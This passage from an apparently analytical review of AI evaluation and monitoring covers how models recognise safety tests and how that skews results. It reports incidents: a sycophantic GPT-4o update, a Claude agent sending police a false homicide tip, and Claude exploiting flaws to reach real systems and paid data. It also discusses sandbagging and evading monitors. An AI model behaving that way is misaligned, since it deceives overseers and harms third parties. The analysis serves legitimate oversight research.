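*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Let $r_T$ be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and $r_R$ the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is being tested, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike,

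$$\text{real rate} - \text{test rate} = (r_T - r_R)(m_0 - m_1).$$

The formula for the error is a product, so a test is accurate if the model can't recognise it or if recognising it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The formula doesn't include whether the model mentions the test.

Even a small reaction to suspected testing matters when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 0.1% of other cases. With OpenAI's recognition rates for traditional tests, 10,000 test cases would contain 0.1 failures on average, compared with about nine in 10,000 real conversations.

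Those recognition rates probably overstate $r_T$, because OpenAI asked the detector directly, and a model doing a task may never consider the question. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if the question is good and the model answers honestly. So the same measurement gives a lower bound on how different the inputs are and a rough upper bound on how often the model notices.

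### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how well models can tell that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2026 with 12 models and newer benchmarks, and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

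An AUC also gives a bound on $d$. Whatever threshold the detector uses, its TPR is at most its FPR plus $d$, which limits the area under the curve to $1 - (1-d)^2/2$. Rearranging gives

$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUC})}.$$

The same formula holds for the accuracy of a model that sees one test transcript and one real transcript and has to pick out the test.

The UK's AISI used such pairs to check its own safety test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and produced the tools' outputs. Souly and colleagues made the setting realistic by copying the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They found no sabotage, and wanted to know whether this was because the models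 had recognised the simulation.

They distinguished two reasons a model might suspect a test. The environment can look fake, for example because a tool returns implausible output, or the task can look like something only a tester would set. To test the environment separately, they took tasks that AISI staff had really given to Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. Most of the models they asked did worse than chance at telling the simulated transcripts from the real ones, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models identified simulated transcripts much more reliably when the transcripts contained opportunities for sabotage, often citing the high stakes.

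AISI later tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card. Opus 4.6 picked out the simulated conversation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

| Comparison | AUC or accuracy | Smallest possible $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, best model, all transcripts | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Needham and colleagues, best model, agents only | 0.95 | 0.68 |
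| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| AISI, ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| AISI, simulated research work, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

These bounds ignore sampling error, and each applies only to the transcripts in that study.

Some of this ability may be little more than sensitivity to format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), and 24 did better than chance. They then used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The AUC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, close to guessing, because it had been recognising the layout of benchmark questions.

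The difference between recognizing a test and reacting to its format matters for judging whether models understand their situation. It matters less for validation, because a model that reacts to multiple-choice formatting will also behave differently in tests, although formatting is easier to fix.

### What models say about being tested

Remarks in the model's reasoning, such as a guess that the conversation is a test, are the easiest sign to monitor but a poor measure of whether the model recognises tests. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed the models a single simulated interaction and asked what it was, Opus 4.6 recognised it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Someone who tracked only the remarks would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was less able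 to recognise tests.

How often a model mentions that it may be in a test also depends on what the tester can read. Souly and colleagues found no such mentions from GPT-5, although they had no access to its reasoning. They counted any mention of a possible test, but the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open models' remarks about being tested with readings taken from their activations. In every model, at least one layer had activations that separated tests from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. However, at least 93.9% of replies to questions from an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and the readings barely predicted which replies did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than for a random direction in the activations. It may be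 low partly because all the questions came from one benchmark and very few replies contained a remark, so there was little variation to measure. There is some link, though, because pushing the activations towards "test" made the models mention tests more often.

A model's remarks about being tested are still useful for comparing kinds of input. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases across two groups of such tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. They also found metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work, in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On both measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

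Newer models show no steady trend. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model does not always express.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Studies disagree about how much evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026), which Kaplan cites, found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

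Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour substantially even if replies that mention the test differ little from those that don't, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose recognition lowers the rate of misbehaviour by 10 percentage points, and the model recognises the test in every reply that mentions it and in 80% of those that don't. The two groups of replies would then differ by only 2 points.

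Changing the prompt is a more direct approach. Nayan and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to 35 open models with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both statements may simply have made the models more careful, so the experiment shows that framing affects compliance, but not that models behave better in tests than in real use.

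Anthropic researchers found four directions in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that separate descriptions of tests from descriptions of ordinary or real situations, and suppressed each in turn. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. Suppressing the other three, or unrelated directions used as controls, had much smaller effects. In scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

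For misuse, $m_0$ may well be higher than $m_1$, and the audits may be too optimistic. Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that the model wonders whether it is being tested as part of how it spots misuse, and would do the same with a real criminal. The near-zero results are only somewhat reassuring, because the suppression was partial. In the blackmail scenario, the model's activations still showed fairly high rates of unstated awareness of being tested.

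Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence about accidental changes. Two AI judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7. Among the 30 questions about self-interest, answers drifted as much on those that looked most like tests as on the others. In the condition where the model mentioned tests most often, on 75% of questions, its behaviour did not change. Kaplan points out that these results don't cover a model that deliberately hides a change.

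### Comparing two versions of a model

When an AI judge scores a model and its predecessor, the judge's errors cancel out of the comparison if it makes the same errors on both. Errors from evaluation awareness cancel out only if both versions recognise the test equally often and change their behaviour by the same amount when they do.

Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 2% of cases when they suspect nothing and in 0.5% when they suspect a test. The old version recognises 12.5% of test cases and the new one 45.5%, the rates at which Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recognised AISI's simulations. The measured rate of misbehaviour then falls from 1.81% to 1.32%. The new version looks 27% safer, although it misbehaves just as often as the old one when it doesn't suspect a test. A monitoring programme that reruns a fixed set of safety tests on every release should therefore also measure how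 often each release recognises them as tests.

### The assessment that Apollo Research declined to give

Kaplan cites a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception and sabotage, declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's system card contains a summary that Apollo co-wrote.

Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and according to the summary, its testing should not count as evidence for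 or against the model's alignment.

Later accounts mention only the model's awareness of being tested, but the lack of time also mattered. Apollo did not claim that nobody could test the model. How often the model remarks on being tested also depends heavily on the test, since AISI recorded such remarks in only 2.3% of its interactions with an early version of the same model. AISI reported its findings, with a warning that evaluation awareness complicated them.

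Anthropic had earlier made a similar decision about its own tests. It left the full results of a suite built from three extreme scenarios out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind.

Declining to draw a conclusion has not become standard practice. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. If the models also differed that much in how often they recognized the test, that would distort the comparison, but their remarks alone are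 not enough to tell whether they did.

More commonly, developers publish results with a caution. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Making tests more realistic

Realistic inputs reduce $r_T - r_R$, and AISI's work shows that this approach can work for ordinary programming tasks. Deployment simulation gets most of its realism without extra work, because real users wrote the messages.

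A rewritten test may still be recognisable in ways that questioning the model doesn't reveal. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts until models did worse than chance at telling tests from real use. Simple classifiers using the activations of small Gemma models could still separate the two almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. Developers who revise a test until the model labels it as real use may therefore be removing only the cues that affect the model's answer.

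Tasks are harder to disguise than environments. An opportunity to sabotage safety research is rare in real use, so a model has good reason to suspect a test when it meets one. Souly and colleagues argue that the test is still accurate if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, because $r_T$ then equals $r_R$ for that task. This argument is sound, but once a company gives its models such work every day, they may stop suspecting a test, and the earlier result would then no longer apply.

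### Measuring real use instead

An operator can avoid the problem by sampling real conversations, because the cases measured are then the cases of interest and $d$ is zero. This is the strongest remedy for common failures, and it does not require a theory of what the model recognises.

Monitoring real use happens after release, so users are exposed to whatever problems the tests missed. It also can't show how a model would handle a dangerous situation that hasn't come up. And it works only for conversations that people really had, so a fixed set of questions that an operator sends to a live service every week is still a test. Kaplan suggests drawing such questions unpredictably from real conversations.

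### Looking inside the model

Internal readings can help estimate both parts of the product. They can show that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, and suppressing the relevant activations gives an estimate of $m_0 - m_1$. Kaplan describes a check by Hua and colleagues (2025) in which the right answer was known, because they had trained the model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during tests as it did with real users.

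Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model, and the readings have errors of their own. To estimate unstated awareness in the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words. It applied the tool at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it. If each description had a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting awareness, and these errors were independent, the method would flag

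$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of transcripts from a model that suspected nothing. The high rates that Anthropic found are therefore hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary conversations.

Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested also has side effects. Anthropic used about the strongest setting that did not noticeably garble the model's output, but some awareness remained. When Heidari and colleagues steered the activations of Qwen3-32B more strongly, the model sometimes returned empty replies.

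Outside evaluators usually can't use these methods, because they can only send prompts and read answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects such tests, and that evaluators need access to models' internals. With that access, Apollo itself could have tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness, though two days between model versions would have left little time to check that the method worked.

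## What monitoring of deployed systems has caught and missed

Deployed systems often have faults that nobody planned to look for, whereas researchers running a controlled experiment know what they changed and can see whether a monitor detects it. Evidence about faults in deployed systems comes from a few outsiders who track commercial models and from accounts that developers publish after something goes wrong.

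### Tracking commercial models from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and well-known attempt, ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach takes thousands of questions and that the versions were openly different. It could therefore show how releases differ, but not whether a provider had made unannounced changes to a model. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

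Chauvin and colleagues, whose later method of asking nearly tied questions appears above, first found a way to run hourly checks for about 14 cents a year. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its 5 to 20 likeliest replies. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over a batch of replies and compares two batches:

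$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{new}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{old}}\right|,$$

where $k$ is the number of different tokens in the lists and $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$.

They used this method to track 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model to customers' software. Each hour, the monitor compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

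This rule is strict to limit false alarms. The tracking adds up to 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours, so an hourly test at the 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 of them. But $S$ exceeds 1.0 only if the tokens' probabilities have moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the field rule would almost certainly miss a single step of fine-tuning, which the method could detect in the laboratory.

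The monitor reported 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints of seven providers, or one change per endpoint about every 14 months. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 years of combined tracking, so their rate of changes this large is probably below 0.43 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

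Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about early cases, and none confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside these companies therefore knows how many of the 37 alarms were correct. Two of the changes appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, and another was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The results are good evidence that hosted models change without notice, but they don't show whether any model got worse.

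The method also depends on what providers allow. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, return log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check there more expensive. It did not add this requirement on its own service.

### The same endpoint two months later

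Repeating a behavioural test can show how a model has changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared tests of two OpenAI endpoints from mid-August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, with their own tests from early October. In each of 14 conversations, a language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-5 graded 20 replies per conversation for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

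In August, the endpoint for ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, so the simulated user and the grader probably did not cause the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues took only two measurements, so they can't say when in those two months the behaviour changed.

The change was an improvement, and customers could infer from the endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, that the model behind it would change. But if a customer had validated a product on it in August, the result would have been out of date by October. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in saying that such changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught", because a customer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a dated version where the provider offers one. Chauvin and colleagues found no change at any OpenAI endpoint,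 including one for a dated version of GPT-4o.

Testing an endpoint also may not reveal how the app behaves. Research assistants held the same 14 conversations by hand in ChatGPT. In the app, ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as through the endpoint and showed about half as much harmful behaviour. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. These figures are rough, with only 14 conversations in each condition. Large differences still matter because OpenAI offers the endpoints for evaluating the app's models.

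Changes to an app's instructions can cause such differences. According to Chauvin and colleagues, altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok model on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Someone monitoring only xAI's endpoints might not have detected any of them.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated test results generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing ratings, preferences and usage patterns after giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the release process included no test for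 sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update.

An A/B test uses real conversations, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. But this one measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. An average can also rise when most users are slightly happier but a few are badly harmed.

The A/B test also judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had added as a training reward. OpenAI believes this added reward helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The test conversations were new, but the evidence was not fully separate from training because the model had been trained to earn good ratings.

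The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. The evidence included user feedback, which had also helped to justify the release. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Replaying old conversations before the release would probably have produced the same flattering replies. But someone would have had to tell the grader to check for flattery or notice it in an open-ended audit.

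Users also run informal tests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed excessive praise, compared ChatGPT's answers with books and other chatbots, or posed as someone else to see whether ChatGPT's answer changed. These checks can reveal sycophancy, but users are less reliable about when it began. One wrote that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May were too agreeable. If that comment refers to 2025, it is almost the opposite of OpenAI's account.

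### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread requests across servers.
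- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
- From 26 August, new code triggered a compiler bug that could make the model skip the likeliest next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks did not reveal the faults, and neither did releasing changes to small groups first. The company opened an investigation in late August because complaints persisted and became more frequent. It deployed fixes on its own service between 2 and 12 September.

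A fault like the first one is hard to detect when it affects few requests. Suppose misrouting reduces the success rate on some task from 80% to 60%. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the operator would need to score nearly a million requests before the change and as many after it. If 16% are affected, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,500 requests in each period are enough. Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes the effect on final results even smaller.

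Breaking the results down by server would make the error much easier to detect. The operator would be looking for a 20-point difference between misrouted requests and the others, which takes only about 80 scored requests from each group. But the operator would have to suspect that the type of server matters. Anthropic has since said that it will run its quality tests continuously on its live systems to catch errors of this kind.

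Complaints can be a more sensitive signal than average quality. Suppose an affected request is ten times as likely as a normal one to lead to a complaint. Complaints then rise by about 7% when 0.8% of requests are affected, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation, and more than double when 16% are affected. This fits Anthropic's account that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal feedback and that negative reports then spiked on 29 August. The company did not immediately connect the spike with that day's routine change.

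The complaints were also confusing. Some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's next requests were likely to go there too. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Outside tracking would have been little help. Chauvin and colleagues tracked ten providers, and Anthropic was not among them. If they had tracked it, a batch of 24 replies would have contained, on average, 0.2 misrouted replies at first and about four in the worst hour.

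### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users began complaining about the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem from April, identifies three causes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted too often | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
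| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The tests had worked for the first change. They showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged that users would accept the trade-off. It reversed the change after users said they preferred better results by default. Better monitoring before release would not have prevented this mistake, because the company already knew that quality would drop and misjudged how much users would care.

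The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it had taken earlier actions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

Many staff used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated experiment on internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public build missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later gave two models the faulty code and the related code to review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

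The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points on a test with a 70% pass rate, the test would need about 3,700 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if both versions do the same tasks.

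The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the post-mortem gives no error bars.

These changes did not affect the service through which customers' own software uses Claude. A customer checking that service with tied prompts could correctly have found no change while Claude Code was getting worse. Fortune (2026) reported that, by the time of the post-mortem, some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

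### A false tip to the police

Users can complain about bad answers because they read them, but an agent can do something harmful without its operator noticing. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police through a real website. This happened in one of Anthropic's internal tests, not during a customer's use.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a Claude model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about a killing, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

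Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. Until then the police had been unaware of the incident. They found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter prevented harm, but it also kept the police from reading the tip and complaining.

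Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

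The false tip would be hard to catch from its text alone, because a short, polite message from a witness looks harmless. Whether it is harmful depends on where the agent sent it and whether it is true. A rule that holds every form submission for approval would have caught it without any judgement about the text, but it would also have stopped many harmless ones.

### Searching old logs

Developers can also search stored transcripts for incidents they missed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In several tests of hacking ability, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the real internet. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

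That scan had left out some transcripts, so even a better classifier would have missed any cases in them. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic noticed the gap and found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

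Finding all four cases is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test of the search. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. A more informative test would be to plant several dozen realistic incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, as Kaplan did with known changes to a model.

Anthropic found the false police tip 19 days after publishing this result. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than the break-ins. But a search for serious security incidents can't rule out other kinds of harmful action.

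### Why the checks missed these faults

OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so running more test conversations would not have revealed it. A developer can add a test after each surprise, as OpenAI did, but needs open-ended review to find problems it has not anticipated. In this case, expert testers provided that review. OpenAI now says it may block a release because of testers' impressions. It does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot estimate the false alarm rate.

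The memory bug in Claude Code had a different cause. Staff would have noticed the agent forgetting things, but the fault did not appear in most of their sessions. The remedy is to test the same build that customers use, under the same conditions, including long and interrupted sessions. This is hard when a company runs many experiments at once. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

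Anthropic measured roughly the right thing for the server faults and the length limits, but not precisely enough. More test cases help with this problem, as does comparing groups in which the fault would be concentrated. An operator can calculate the minimum detectable change in advance and see that an ordinary benchmark will miss a fault affecting 0.8% of requests.

The police tip shows the need to monitor what agents do, including the forms they submit and the servers they contact. Quality scores for the final answer won't reveal a harmful action the agent took along the way. Operators also have to review the logs promptly, because they can't stop a harmful action if nobody reads the log for 72 days.

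User reports were important in the OpenAI case and in both sets of quality problems at Anthropic. They take little effort to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. But they work only if someone sees the output and can tell that it is wrong, as programmers can when code fails. Patients can't easily tell what a discharge summary leaves out.

### Faults that never become public

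*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures and found that 53% were silent, meaning people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review, often weeks or months later. This is a rough figure from one independent researcher. The incidents are not a random sample, and one category of failure counts as silent by definition. The examples include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not a language model.

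A larger problem is that such collections include only incidents that someone has noticed and made public. They leave out undetected failures and most of the faults that developers catch before release, which companies have little reason to publish.

Suppose a company introduces 100 faults in a year, and its tests stop 80 of them before release. Users notice ten of the other 20, and the company publishes post-mortems on five of those ten. Someone who read only those five would conclude that the tests always fail and that users always notice, although the tests caught 80% of the faults and users noticed half of the rest. A company whose tests stopped only ten of its 100 faults could publish the same five post-mortems.

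Companies choose what to disclose, so their post-mortems can't show how often a monitoring technique works or which company monitors best. A company that publishes three may simply be more open than one that publishes none. Post-mortems do prove that particular failures are possible, and they often explain the mechanism in more detail than outsiders could discover, though outsiders usually can't check the dates or the shares of affected traffic.

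Developers could make these accounts more useful by also publishing how many updates they tested, how many they stopped, and how many alarms proved false. These figures would still leave out the faults nobody noticed. A developer could estimate the number of those only by planting known faults and counting how many the monitoring misses.

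## What practitioners report and what official guidance covers

Post-mortems describe a few faults at a few companies. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered broader evidence by asking people who build, run or study AI systems what makes those systems difficult to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, reports their answers. It lists problems and does not recommend solutions.

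### The NIST consultation

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants. NIST counts about 200 outside experts in all, plus staff from more than ten federal agencies. Its team also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

| Category | Question | One difficulty raised |
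|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Operators lack reliable correct answers to score it against |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for its users? | Users ignore surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
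| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one incident |

Human factors accounted for a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security accounted for a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

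### Labels, baselines and drift

Participants complained about a lack of good ground truth labels. Without them, an operator can't easily set a baseline, the normal level of performance against which to judge later results. One participant asked whether anyone had established baselines at all. Others wanted "deviation thresholds", the size of change that should trigger a review. In practice, a threshold should be no smaller than the test's minimum detectable change. An operator that promises to act on a two-point drop will usually fail to do so if its test can detect only a ten-point drop.

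Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and what happens to drift monitoring when operators react quickly to its findings. The second question arises when, for example, a hospital notices that AI-written summaries have begun to omit allergies and changes the prompt the next day. The results from before and after the change come from two different systems, so comparing them no longer shows whether the model itself is drifting. The hospital has to record every such change and start a new baseline after the larger ones.

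None of these problems is unique to advanced AI, since banks also wait a year for labels. The evidence that they affect language models in particular is weaker than it appears. Rao and colleagues cite only one paper on detecting drift, by Dolin and colleagues, and it deliberately excludes language models. On labels, they cite the same paper and another about judging language models' outputs.

Rao and colleagues also remark that the tools for automatically monitoring traditional machine learning "cover only a small collection of the measures required" for more advanced systems. They say this in their introduction and don't support it with a count or a test of such tools. It is still plausible, because drift tests and accuracy tracking mostly serve the functionality category and do little for the other five. But they warn against assuming that everything has to be invented from scratch, and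 cite a paper suggesting that useful monitoring methods may already exist in research that describes them in different terms.

### Worries about deception

Under security, the report lists only one specific barrier: detecting deceptive behaviour. Participants asked whether a model might be trying to subvert its monitoring or deliberately performing below its ability ("sandbagging"). According to the papers cited in support, an AI system could behave well while monitored and pursue other goals when it expects not to be caught.

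There was no comparable worry about older models, but the consultation shows only that practitioners have it. The experiments on evaluation awareness in an earlier section are much better evidence of how often models recognise tests and what difference that makes.

The comments don't mention another difference between testing and monitoring real use. If a model behaves well because it believes that every conversation may be checked, its users still get the good behaviour. The measured rate is misleading only if the model can tell which conversations the operator will check. The operator can guard against that by choosing a random sample after the conversations end.

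### How much the quotations can prove

A workshop comment is good evidence that somebody has a problem, but it can't show how common the problem is. Rao and colleagues don't say how many people raised each difficulty, and the participants were not a random sample of operators. NIST invited the participants in the two small workshops. At the large one, about 84 of the 157 called themselves academic researchers and about 42 called themselves deployers or distributors, although people could choose more than one role.

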